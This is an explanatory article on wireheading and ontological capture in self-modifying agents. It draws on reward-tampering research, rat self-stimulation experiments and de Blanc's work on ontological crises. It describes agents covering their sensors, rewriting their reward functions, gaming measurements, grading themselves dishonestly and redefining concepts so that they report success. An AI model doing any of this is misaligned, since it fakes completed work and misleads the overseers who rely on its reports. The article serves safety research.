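# Wireheading and ontological capture in self-modifying agents

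## Reward, drives and self-modification

Wireheading is a failure in which an agent raises its own score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The agent may be an animal, a person or a computer program, and the score may be a feeling of pleasure or a number in a memory register. In ontological capture, a related but less familiar failure, the agent's drive leads it to change its concepts until something its earlier self would have rejected counts as success, while its signals and goal stay the same. Both failures depend on the agent's ability to act on itself as well as on its surroundings.

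### The agent loop

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) start from the standard model, in which an agent picks an action at each step and the environment then returns a percept, which is everything the agent takes in at that step. In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from numerical rewards, the percept consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far.

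A household robot might be rewarded for a clean kitchen. Its actions are things like wiping a counter or driving to the charger, and its observation is a camera picture. Once a minute, a small program inside the robot estimates from the picture how much of the kitchen is clean and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The number is the reward signal and the program is the reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this kind of object an implemented reward function, which converts information about the state of the world into a number for the agent to maximise. The word "implemented" matters because the program sits on a chip in the same body as the arms the robot controls.

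A utility function is a broader thing, a rule that scores whole histories or states of the world. Everitt and colleagues let it give each step a score u between 0 and 1 and then add up the steps with a discount:

total utility = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the agent prefers early utility to late. With γ = 0.9, a spotless kitchen now counts for 1, the same kitchen ten steps later counts for about 0.35, and no history can total more than 10. Reward is the special case in which the utility at each step is the signal just received. A utility function can also depend on more than the signal. For example, the owner might write one that gives credit for a clean picture only if the history shows the robot wiping something first. Everitt and colleagues consider this the main advantage of utility functions over plain reward, because a goal that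 depends on the agent's actions can rule out some ways of faking the signal.

The robot's policy is the rule that picks its next action from its history. Its world model, or ontology, is the set of concepts and causal relations it uses to represent its surroundings, such as counters, stains, sponges, and the fact that a wet sponge removes a stain. The formal work reduces this model to a "belief", the probability of each possible percept after a given history and action. This makes proofs easier but leaves out the concepts, where ontological capture happens.

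The value function is the agent's estimate of the total future score that an action or plan will bring. Suppose the battery is low and the robot plans three steps ahead. If it wipes at once, its expected rewards are 0.6, 0.6 and then 0, because the battery dies and the dishes pile up. With γ = 0.9, that plan has a value of 0.6 + 0.54 + 0 = 1.14. If it charges first, its expected rewards are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the value is 0.2 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 1.74. The robot therefore charges first, even though its next reward will be lower.

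### Habit and foresight

Agents can make a choice like that in two different ways. A model-free agent tracks how much reward each action has brought in each kind of situation and repeats the most rewarding one, without needing any idea why it was rewarded. A model-based agent uses its world model to predict what an action would lead to and judges the predicted outcome. If the owner moves the sponge to a new drawer, a model-free robot keeps opening the old drawer until low reward weakens the habit, while a model-based robot that saw the move goes straight to the new one.

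The difference matters for wireheading. If a smear of white soap on the camera lens makes every surface look clean, a model-free robot can discover this only by accident, but once it has, the reward strengthens smearing just as it would strengthen wiping. A model-based robot can work out beforehand that soap on the lens would produce high readings. This gives it a reason to smear the lens if it ranks outcomes by the reward it will receive, but not if it ranks them by the state of the kitchen. Tomasik (2014) makes a similar suggestion about organisms in general, which he calls speculative. He proposes that many may avoid faking their reward signals either because they are too dumb to find the trick or because they are smart enough to see that it would defeat their present goals.

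### What an agent can change in itself

Any agent that is part of the world it acts on, and has versatile enough limbs, can in principle alter itself. Everitt and colleagues mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its own code, and also a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, so the change need not be clever or even intended. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, names sensors, memory, program and model of the world as parts that a machine could modify besides its reward function. For the kitchen robot, the possibilities look like this:

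| Part changed | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Hold a photograph of a clean kitchen in front of its camera |
| Goal | Replace its reward function with a line of code that always returns 1 |
| Concepts | Redraw "kitchen" so that the word covers only the counter it has already wiped |
| Policy | Adopt a fixed rule of mopping every hour, whatever the camera shows |
| Code | Rewrite its image software to run twice as fast |

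The photograph is a home-made version of the delusion box, a device imagined by the researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that lets an agent choose what it observes. Wireheading involves changes to inputs and goals, while the redrawn "kitchen" is a case of ontological capture.

A change of policy or code may be harmless or beneficial. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. A blanket penalty on self-modification would block such improvements along with dangerous changes, which is one reason Everitt and colleagues look for a different safeguard. They also distinguish ordinary learning from self-modification. A robot that changes its behavior as it receives rewards is still following a single policy, because a policy takes the whole history as input, including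 those rewards.

### Rats, patients and a short story

The idea that an animal might pursue its reward directly came out of an accident at McGill University in Montreal. In 1953 the psychologist James Olds aimed an electrode at a region of a rat's midbrain that controls sleep, but missed. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account. Olds gave the rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it walked into corner A of a large box, and the rat kept going back there. By the next day he could steer it to almost any spot by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. Later he withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of both arms and the shock halfway down the right one. The rat learned to run to the halfway point and stop there, and it never went on to the food.

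Years later, Olds acted out the rat's reaction to the first shock for a few colleagues in his laboratory. He stopped short and looked up as if to say "whatever it was, I want to do it again," which is a reasonable illustration of model-free choice.

In 1954, Olds and Peter Milner, then a graduate student in the same laboratory, published the experiment that made the discovery famous. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the procedure. Each rat had an electrode in its brain and a large lever in its box. For three hours, pressing the lever sent current to the electrode, and then for thirty minutes it did nothing. The experimenters divided the session into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat responded at least once. Comparing the two periods makes the result convincing, because a rat that presses mainly when the lever delivers current is presumably pressing for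 the current.

According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for students, the experiment used 15 rats. Four had electrodes in the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain. They pressed the lever in 75 to 92 per cent of the intervals with the current on, and in 6 to 21 per cent with it off. A rat with its electrode in the caudate nucleus responded 4 per cent of the time in both conditions. Two others, with electrodes in the medial geniculate, never pressed the lever with the current on but did with it off, which suggests that they disliked the shock. Four septal rats are a tiny sample, but the difference in their responses is hard to attribute to chance.

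In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) measured how strong the appetite for brain stimulation was. Rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next lever, and well-fed rats running for stimulation endured far more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food and were running for a meal. One rat pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But the strength of the appetite depended on where the electrodes were placed, and rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down markedly when they had the lever all day.

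Later accounts have exaggerated the 1950s rat experiments. Yampolskiy writes that the rats lost all interest in food, water and sleep, and died early. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), a history of the idea, reports that no rats died in the original experiments and that the evidence for self-starvation came from a later study, in 1971. Olds's rat that slept and woke again fits the milder version. Later neuroscientists have also asked whether the current gave pleasure or only a craving for more. This hardly weakens the example for a theory of agents, since wireheading requires only that the signal steers behaviour.

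Human trials followed. The American psychiatrist Robert Galbraith Heath had been placing electrodes in the brains of patients with epilepsy or schizophrenia since the early 1950s, and in the 1960s he let some of them press the button themselves. They reported intense pleasure and an overwhelming urge to repeat it. However, *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* notes that in 1964 Heath described varying degrees of sexual arousal in 54 patients, but never orgasm. Heath later tried to use the stimulation to change a gay patient's sexual orientation, which in agent terms was an attempt to rewrite the goal rather than just supply the reward signal. There is no evidence that it worked, and The Next Web calls the episode ethically and scientifically disastrous.

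The word "wireheading" comes from fiction. Larry Niven's story about a man who dies with a current running into the pleasure centre of his brain appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 as "The Organleggers". SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging* records that Niven's collection of the same year retitled it "Death by Ecstasy". People with the implant that delivers the current are called "wireheads", a term that writers on artificial intelligence later borrowed for machines.

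### Would a rational machine do it?

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their utility measurement systems from corruption. This is nearly the opposite of the view that any machine clever enough to find its own reward centre will stimulate it compulsively, as rats do. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

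*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's conference talk on the paper, explains the reasoning. A system picks the actions that it expects to serve its goal. Changing its own software is also an action, and an important one because it affects everything the system does afterwards. If the change alters the goal, the later system will work for the new goal and neglect the old one, or act against it. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. The system judges the change by the goal it has now, before the change, so it sees the change as a loss and refuses.

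Suppose the kitchen robot's utility is the number of days in the year on which the kitchen is clean, and it expects 300. If it swaps this goal for one that gives full marks to everything, it will sit in its charger and the kitchen will be clean on perhaps ten days. The altered robot would rate that year as perfect, but the present robot makes the decision using its current goal, so it compares 300 with 10.

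The same reasoning is supposed to guard against what Yampolskiy calls counterfeit utility, a score obtained without the productive work that normally earns it. Omohundro added the condition that the utility function must refer to the real outcome, not the record of it. A chess robot, for example, will have a register that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is the value of that register, it can score higher by running a subprogram that increments the register than by playing chess. If the function refers to games actually won, incrementing the register gains it nothing. This condition is demanding, and a robot designed only to maximize its reward signal fails it from the start.

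Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal preservation. A utility function might refer to itself, such as one that rewards the system for every moment in which its stored function has the value zero. Storing the function might take so many resources that the system benefits from deleting unused parts. In a conflict, a system might add a goal of taking revenge even when doing so leaves it worse off, and reveal the change to deter its opponents. He thought the first two unlikely in practice and the third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, more interesting.

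Omohundro relied on the expected-utility theorem, which holds roughly that an agent can be exploited if its choices do not maximise some expected utility. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem does not show that a machine will be driven to maximise expected utility. That seems right, but it weakens the claim that every advanced system will end up with a tidy utility function more than it weakens the case for goal preservation, which requires only that a system has a goal, foresees the effects of changing it and judges those effects by its current goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the arguments for such drives intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. Yampolskiy concludes that wireheading is still an unsolved problem for self-improving machines above a certain capacity. Everitt and colleagues formalised the argument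 for goal preservation and found situations in which it fails.

What an agent's drive aims at therefore matters a great deal. A drive for pleasure aims at the reward signal itself, curiosity at knowledge or surprise, a drive for status at approval or rank, and a drive for fitness at survival or selection. An agent with any of these drives might wirehead by tampering with its inputs or rewriting its goal. It might also fall to ontological capture. A curious agent would do so if it came to count as discovery what its earlier self would have called noise.

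## What counts as wireheading

An agent that raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure is wireheading only if it does so by input tampering or goal rewriting. Input tampering alters the signals that reach the reward or utility function but leaves the function unchanged. Goal rewriting replaces the function with one that is easier to satisfy.

### Two links between world and score

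The kitchen robot's score depends on two links, one made by its camera and the other by its scoring program:

kitchen → picture → score

Suppose 40 per cent of the kitchen is clean, so the score is 0.4. The robot can raise it to 1 by wiping every surface, which changes the kitchen but not how the picture depends on the kitchen or how the program scores the picture. It can also cover its camera with a photograph of a clean kitchen, which is input tampering. The picture then no longer depends on the kitchen, although the program scores pictures as before. Or the robot can edit the program to return 1 for any picture, which is goal rewriting.

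Covering the lens with a photograph has a drawback that editing the scoring program doesn't. If the robot steers by the same camera that feeds the program, it can no longer see where it is going and may not find its charger. A robot that edits the program can still see the dirt, but the program now gives it full marks anyway. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the need for information discourages input tampering somewhat, but not when the reward function has its own camera. Editing is also harder to punish. An intact program could in principle lower the robot's score for covering the lens, but it can't penalize the robot once the robot has replaced it.

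The robot might also overwrite the memory register where the score arrives, leaving the camera and program alone. If its utility function returns the last number received, that number is an input to the function, so overwriting it is input tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* instead groups the program's output with its source code. The choice of category matters little, because overwriting the score leaves the kitchen dirty.

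### Rival uses of the word

Researchers agree about the examples more than about the word. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chess-playing agent that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A sufficiently intelligent agent, they argue, will realise that it can modify its sensors to report the maximum reward whatever happens on the board. In their model a judge sees the true position and gives out an "inner reward", but the agent receives only

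observed reward = d(inner reward)

where d is a "self-delusion function". While the sensors are intact, d passes the number on unchanged. After the agent has tampered with them, d turns every number into 1.

In a companion paper from the same year, Everitt and colleagues describe a chess agent that types its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. They call this hedonistic self-modification. They reserve "wireheading" for subverting the evidence or reward that comes from the environment, which they don't count as self-modification. Under the definition above, both chess agents wirehead, one by input tampering and the other by goal rewriting.

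By 2021 the meaning of "wireheading" had almost reversed since 2016. The 2021 version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which Everitt and Hutter wrote with two colleagues, uses the word for tampering with the program that computes the reward, and uses a separate name for falsifying the program's inputs.

Herd, Read and colleagues use the word more broadly in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, to mean deliberate editing of an agent's motivation or representations that makes its effective goals easier to attain. Their definition includes representation hacking, which overlaps with ontological capture, but excludes changes that aren't deliberate. They call it motivation drift when a person simply comes to like mushrooms, and they would presumably not count a model-free robot that smears soap on its lens by accident as wireheading either. It seems better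 to leave deliberation out of the definition, because a learned habit of smearing the lens does the same damage as a plan to smear it.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, starts from the rat with a wire in its brain. For an agent with a reward signal, the delusion box is a precise counterpart of that wire, because the agent's own action raises the reward it observes. An agent without a reward signal has no exact counterpart to the wire, but Hibbard considers the delusion box a natural way to extend the term "wireheading" to such agents. This usage covers input tampering well but leaves out goal rewriting.

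Using one word for both forms of wireheading is convenient, but a fix for one may not fix the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent of a certain design will not change its utility function, but they note in a footnote that the proof does not rule out the same agent altering the chessboard program to report high rewards.

### Kinds of reward tampering

The most careful classification is the one in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. It covers inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward:

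| Kind | What the agent changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function tampering: wireheading | The program that computes the reward, or its output | An agent uses a bug in some versions of Super Mario to run its own code and set its score |
| Reward function tampering: feedback tampering | The process that trains or updates the reward function | An agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer designs an update of its own |
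| Input tampering | The information that reaches the reward function | A self-driving car finds a GPS bug that places it at its destination, and stops driving |

Every row depends on what the user intended. The user assumes certain conditions, such as that the agent will not edit the scoring code. The agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions. It tampers with the inputs if it changes the relation between them and the facts that matter for the task "beyond its intended range of variation". A kitchen robot's owner expects this relation to change a little whenever the robot turns its head, but putting a photograph over the camera lens is outside the intended range.

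The restriction to facts that matter for the task is essential because, with the photograph in place, the camera still shows exactly what is in front of it. The photograph changes the camera's relation to the dirt but not its relation to the world as a whole.

A small grid world in the same paper makes the dependence on intention very plain. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and receives

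reward = a × (diamonds in the area) + b × (rocks in the area)

The user wants diamonds, so a should be 1 and b should be −1, but the program starts with the two values swapped. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the values. If it steps on either of two other squares, it flips a or b itself. An agent that simply maximises its reward sets both to 1 and then collects everything. Stepping on a square is an ordinary move, and it counts as tampering only because the designers interpret two of the squares as the reward function and assume the agent will keep off them. The paper accepts that nobody could detect tampering without that interpretation.

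### Ordinary reward hacking

Suppose instead that the kitchen robot shuts the dirty dishes in the oven. The camera is accurate, and the program correctly reports that every visible surface is clean, but the owner wanted clean dishes. This is ordinary reward hacking, in which the measurement works as built but measures the wrong thing.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as the subset of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. They make the distinction because a badly chosen reward calls for a better one, while wireheading calls for an agent that does not control its reward signal. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) likewise uses "wireheading" for direct manipulation of reward channels and "reward hacking" for the exploitation of badly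 specified objectives. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead divides reward hacking into cases caused by flawed reward signals and cases caused by loopholes in the environment. It calls that boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environment specify a task together.

Africa and Ting also offer a formal test. An action is task-focused if it affects what the agent observes only by changing the state of the world:

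O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′)

The formula means that once the new state s′ is known, the action a gives no further information about the observation o. Wiping a counter meets this condition. Holding up the photograph fails it if "state" means only the kitchen surfaces, but meets it if the state includes everything in the room, including the photograph. So the formula works only after someone has decided which facts the state includes. One of their examples of reward hacking raises the same difficulty. A robot gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. This changed the camera's image without producing a grasp, which looks more like input tampering than a badly chosen measure.

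Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested reward hacking and input tampering in the same kind of agent. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They were rewarded for reaching the goal, but they also had three artificial needs, and gained reward when a need fell and lost reward when it grew. Metoyer calls it "farming" when an agent repeatedly drops and picks up the key because each pick-up relieves a need, and classes this as reward hacking. In some runs the agents also had an action that set all three needs to zero. Using it is input tampering, because it changes the numbers used to calculate the reward. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20, even though farming never persisted there, which shows that the two failures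 can occur separately.

The experiment also counts against defining wireheading as whatever a perfect reward-maximiser would do. Relieving needs could yield at most 0.75 reward per episode, and on every layout Metoyer checked, some route to the goal yielded more. The best plan used the reset once or twice and still solved the task. The agents that failed acted almost at random, so the tampering was more an obstacle to their learning than a strategy.

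AI safety researchers have also tried to separate wireheading from other reward hacking by the size of what the agent takes over. Suppose an AI is assigned to raise atmospheric pressure, as measured by the world's barometers. If it seals each barometer under a small dome and pumps in air, it is wireheading, because it has captured a narrow measuring channel. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result is a disaster but not wireheading, because the pressure really has gone up. The domes could grow until they merged into one around the planet, and the wireheading would not stop at any particular size. This vagueness is only a weak objection to the distinction, since the cases at either end stay clear.

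### Hard cases

A score is "meant" to measure something only if somebody intends it to. For the kitchen robot that person is the owner, so the same act can be wireheading for one owner and not for another. Holding up the photograph is not wireheading if the owner is testing whether the camera can be fooled, because fooling the camera is then the robot's task.

Whether self-grading counts as tampering also depends on the designer's intention. In Africa and Ting's set-up, a language model writes an answer and then a grade, and the grade is its reward. This is like a teacher letting a student grade her own exam. If the student gives herself full marks for wrong answers, she is tampering even though she was allowed to set the grade and it was recorded as she wrote it, because the teacher assumed she would grade honestly. The student's own goals give a less definite answer. If she only wanted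 the certificate, she has it, and only the teacher's purpose has failed, but if she wanted to find out whether she was ready for medical school, she has fooled herself as well.

For people, the natural standard is what they themselves cared about beforehand, because nobody designed human pleasure to measure anything. Hibbard applies this standard to methamphetamine. He writes that he avoids becoming an addict because he foresees that addiction would change his motives until he no longer valued his health or his relations with his wife, both of which he values now. The high would raise his reward signal directly, and the addiction would change his goals. Herd and colleagues call euphoric drugs the most common real-world example of wireheading. That description fits someone who gives up what she cares about for the drug better than it fits someone who drinks a glass of wine to relax with friends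 and does relax.

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a purer case, in which neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose your next two years of experiences from a library, and once inside you believe it is all real. Nozick expects people to refuse because they want to do things, not just experience doing them, and because they want to be a certain sort of person, which someone floating in a tank is not. The machine would also confine them to a human-made reality.

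Nozick's experience machine is the equivalent of a delusion box for agents. Everitt and Hutter remark that a reward-maximising agent would enter it, and that an agent whose utility function scores the state of the world would not. So plugging in is input tampering for a person whose goal is to write a novel, but a person who wants only the experience of writing one gets what she wanted, and by her own goals she has not wireheaded. Nozick also imagines a "result machine", which produces in the world any result you would have produced. He thinks that even this would leave something out, because it lives our lives for us, but using it is not wireheading, because the novel exists.

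Most people say they would refuse to enter the experience machine: 84 per cent in one study and 71 per cent in another, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. But when the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already plugged in, only 13 per cent chose reality. His sample was small, but the result suggests that many people refuse because they prefer to leave things as they are, which makes their refusals weak evidence that they judge their lives by the state of the world. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how life feels but not what people perceive, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Perhaps people mind false perceptions more than artificially improved feelings, though pills are also much more familiar than experience machines.

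Changing a score's inputs counts as tampering only if it weakens or breaks the link between the score and the task. Suppose the kitchen robot has grease on its lens and scores a spotless kitchen at 0.2. Cleaning the lens changes the inputs and raises the score, but it is a repair, because the score now follows the kitchen again. Medicine for depression can be a repair in the same sense, even though it raises a person's mood without first improving anything in her life. If depression keeps her mood low whatever happens, a medicine that lets good news feel good again restores the link between her mood and her life. A drug that made her equally cheerful at a wedding and a funeral would not be a repair, because her mood still wouldn't depend on what happened.

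Her earlier goals usually support the same verdict, since she may want to get back to work or see her friends, and the medicine helps her do it. But severe depression can take away a person's wants, and she may have very few on the day she starts treatment. In that case, the goals she had before she fell ill are the better comparison, so "earlier goals" cannot always mean the goals she held just before the change.

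## What ontological capture is

Wireheading does not change an agent's concepts. The kitchen robot that covers its camera and the one that edits its scoring program both still mean by "kitchen" what they always meant. Suppose a third robot does neither. Its program looks up in the world model which surfaces belong to the kitchen, and returns the share of them that are clean. The model lists ten surfaces, four of them clean, so the score is 0.4. If the robot comes to think of the kitchen as just those four surfaces, the score rises to 1, even though the camera and program are intact and the kitchen is no cleaner.

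Ontological capture is a change in an agent's concepts, favoured by its own drive, after which an unchanged goal counts as met by something its earlier self would have rejected. The phrase has no settled use. Reddekop (2021), writing about relations between states and Indigenous peoples in *Against ontological capture*, uses it in a different sense, to mean the way dominant ideas of reality reassert themselves and shut out more radical questioning. Writers on artificial intelligence have described something close to the failure defined here, but call it "representation hacking" or "ontological crisis".

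In the definition, the earlier self rejects the thing itself rather than a definition of it. An agent that has never heard of protons can't assess a definition of carbon that mentions them, but it can examine a stone and judge whether the stone is what it wanted. A drive favours a change only if the change happens at least partly because it raises the score. If the owner rips out six dirty worktops, the robot's list shrinks and its score rises, but its drive did not help cause the change.

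The agent doesn't have to plan the change. Herd and colleagues point out that an agent can alter its own representations just by selecting its environment or directing its learning and attention. A robot that spends its time studying clean counters might come to represent a kitchen as a clean counter.

### Neighbouring failures

Concepts also change through ordinary learning, a process Herd and colleagues call representation drift. Their example is a person who decides that "pets" should include cows, and that cows therefore deserve the same protection. The goal is still to protect pets, but it now covers more animals, so the change doesn't make the person's drive easier to satisfy.

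A darker example of theirs is closer to the border between drift and capture. An agent at first makes people happy in conventional ways. As its understanding grows, it decides that it can serve the goal better by forcibly giving them heroin. If it reached this view of happiness through honest but bad reasoning, it has drifted. If it reached the view because heroin is easier to supply than a good life, its drive has captured the concept. An observer who saw only that the agent was giving people heroin could not tell which had happened.

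In an ontological crisis, the agent replaces its world model and its goal is no longer well defined. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals based on that faith have become obsolete or even nonsensical. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) describes such a person, who used to help the poor because of the Bible's teaching. She still wants to help them after losing her faith, so she looks for a new basis, perhaps a moral theory of the common good.

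An agent in crisis has no usable score, whereas a captured agent has a high one. A crisis can lead to capture, because the agent has to repair its goal somehow and its drive may favour a lenient repair. Capture is probably also harder to notice. Pärnpuu reproduces the researcher Stuart Armstrong's ranking of how dangerous the things a crisis might do to an AI would be. Armstrong sees no danger if the world becomes incomprehensible to the AI, and maximal danger if the crisis adds a lot of noise to the utility function, because people would find the change difficult to detect. A captured agent likewise goes on acting competently and reporting success.

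| Failure | What changes | What drives the change | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal rewriting | The scoring rule | The agent's drive | The program returns 1 for any picture |
| Representation drift | Concepts | Ordinary learning | The robot learns that the pantry is part of the kitchen |
| Ontological crisis | The world model, so that the goal no longer applies | Ordinary learning | The new model contains shapes and temperatures but no "surfaces" |
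| Ontological capture | Concepts | The agent's drive | "Kitchen" shrinks to the surfaces already clean |

Representation hacking is the established concept closest to ontological capture. Herd and colleagues define it as deliberately changing the representations in a world model so that they trigger more predictions of value. They imagine an agent that values cute, fluffy bunnies and decides that simulating bunnies is a better use of its time than maintaining habitats for physical ones.

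The example covers two different failures. If the simulation feeds the agent false sense-data and the agent believes the rabbits are real, the agent has tampered with its inputs, and the simulation is a delusion box. If the agent knows that the rabbits are software but still counts them as rabbits, its concept of a rabbit has widened to include them, and this is ontological capture. Ontological capture is therefore narrower than representation hacking because it excludes cases where the agent's senses are fooled, but broader because it doesn't require deliberation.

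Herd and colleagues cite the popularity of video games and Buddhism as evidence that people are drawn to representation hacking. They rightly call the games weak evidence, since hardly anyone who builds a city in a game believes they have met a goal of building a real one. Buddhism, which teaches people to reinterpret the meaning and value of what happens to them, fits better in one way because reinterpretation is the aim. But practitioners usually endorse it beforehand, so their earlier selves don't reject the result.

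Their remedy is a model-based agent whose goals are defined so carefully that simulations cannot fulfil them. They admit that such fixed goals make representation drift more dangerous.

### De Blanc's map between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) was the first formal treatment of a goal that must survive a change in the agent's model of the world. De Blanc imagines an agent that was taught classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined the goal in terms of moving atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may not refer to atoms, and it isn't obvious how the agent should score any state of the new model.

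A designer can avoid an ontological crisis by writing the goal in terms of percepts, since the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because it invites wireheading.

He works with very simple models. Each has a finite number of hidden states. For every action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent's utility function U assigns a number to every state of the old model, O₀. To score the states of the new model, O₁, de Blanc looks for a map φ that translates new states into old ones, and then applies the old function:

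new utility of a state s = U(φ(s))

The map can be probabilistic. For example, if a new state has an equal chance of corresponding to either of two old states, its utility is the average of theirs.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled their states, and to match states exactly when the structures are the same. He therefore adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new, and requires each model to be able to simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the answer back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. Both models should also expect the same sensor readings. The best pair of maps makes this sum as small as possible:

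Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero for a perfect match and infinite if the approximation gives zero probability to an outcome that has a positive probability in the other set.

His worked example is a corridor. The agent believes that it has four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for square 4 and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search from random starting values ten times, and the best map looked like this:

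| New square | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The ends translate cleanly because the agent can see them, but the middle translates less cleanly. If the goal had been to stand on old square 2, the same map would have given new square 2 a utility of 1 and new square 3 a utility of about 0.5, even though new square 3 didn't exist when the programmers wrote the goal.

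The map also predicts poorly in the middle. If the agent is on new square 3 and moves right, the old model starts with equal probabilities for old squares 2 and 3, and the move shifts these to old squares 3 and 4. Translated back, the prediction is 0.14 for new square 3, 0.36 for new square 4 and 0.50 for new square 5, when the agent is in fact certain to land on new square 4.

In the corridor example, capture would occur if the agent used a less accurate map that translates both new square 4 and new square 5 as the old right end. U is unchanged, but the utilities of the new squares become 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, so an agent starting from the left reaches utility 1 a step sooner. An agent that rewrote its goal directly in the new model could end up with the same five utilities. Locking the utility function would prevent that rewrite, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from using the inaccurate map.

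De Blanc's sum does rule out that map. On new square 4, the map makes the old model predict seeing the right end, while the new model predicts seeing neither end, so the divergence is infinite. More generally, the sum doesn't include utility, so the agent's drive can't bias the result. De Blanc also suggests that programmers could have the translation done for a whole family of possible models before they switch the agent on. Such an agent would never choose a translation itself, but it would have no translation to use if the true model lay outside the family.

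De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large models. It assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and it doesn't handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths. He is also uneasy about separating uncertainty over which model is correct from uncertainty over which state the world is in. The method has a further gap in dealing with capture, because the sum compares predictions and is therefore the same for two maps that predict equally well, even if they differ in what counts as success.

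### The diamond maximiser

The standard test case is a machine that tries to make as much diamond as possible. The article *Ontology identification* uses diamond because the amount of it seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. In the machine's world model, a carbon atom is a basic object of type 6, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects with four type-6 neighbours.

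Then the machine learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no objects of type 6. If the goal is taken literally, every possible future now scores zero. This is an ontological crisis. The obvious fix is to redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons. *Ontology identification* calls this redefinition utility rebinding and notes that nobody has a general formula for it.

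Suppose the machine checks its output with a testing instrument, and every diamond it has made so far has passed. Capture would occur if, after its model changed, the machine instead translated "diamond" as "whatever passes the test" and switched to a cheaper crystal that also passes. Before the change, it would have rejected that crystal, because its old model already listed those atoms as a different type.

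*Diamond maximizer* tries to rule out such routes with a stricter definition. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and any precise account of bonding is acceptable, provided it has no "unforeseen maximum" at things that people wouldn't recognise as diamonds. That proviso is the most important part of the definition, because a lenient translation would introduce exactly that kind of maximum.

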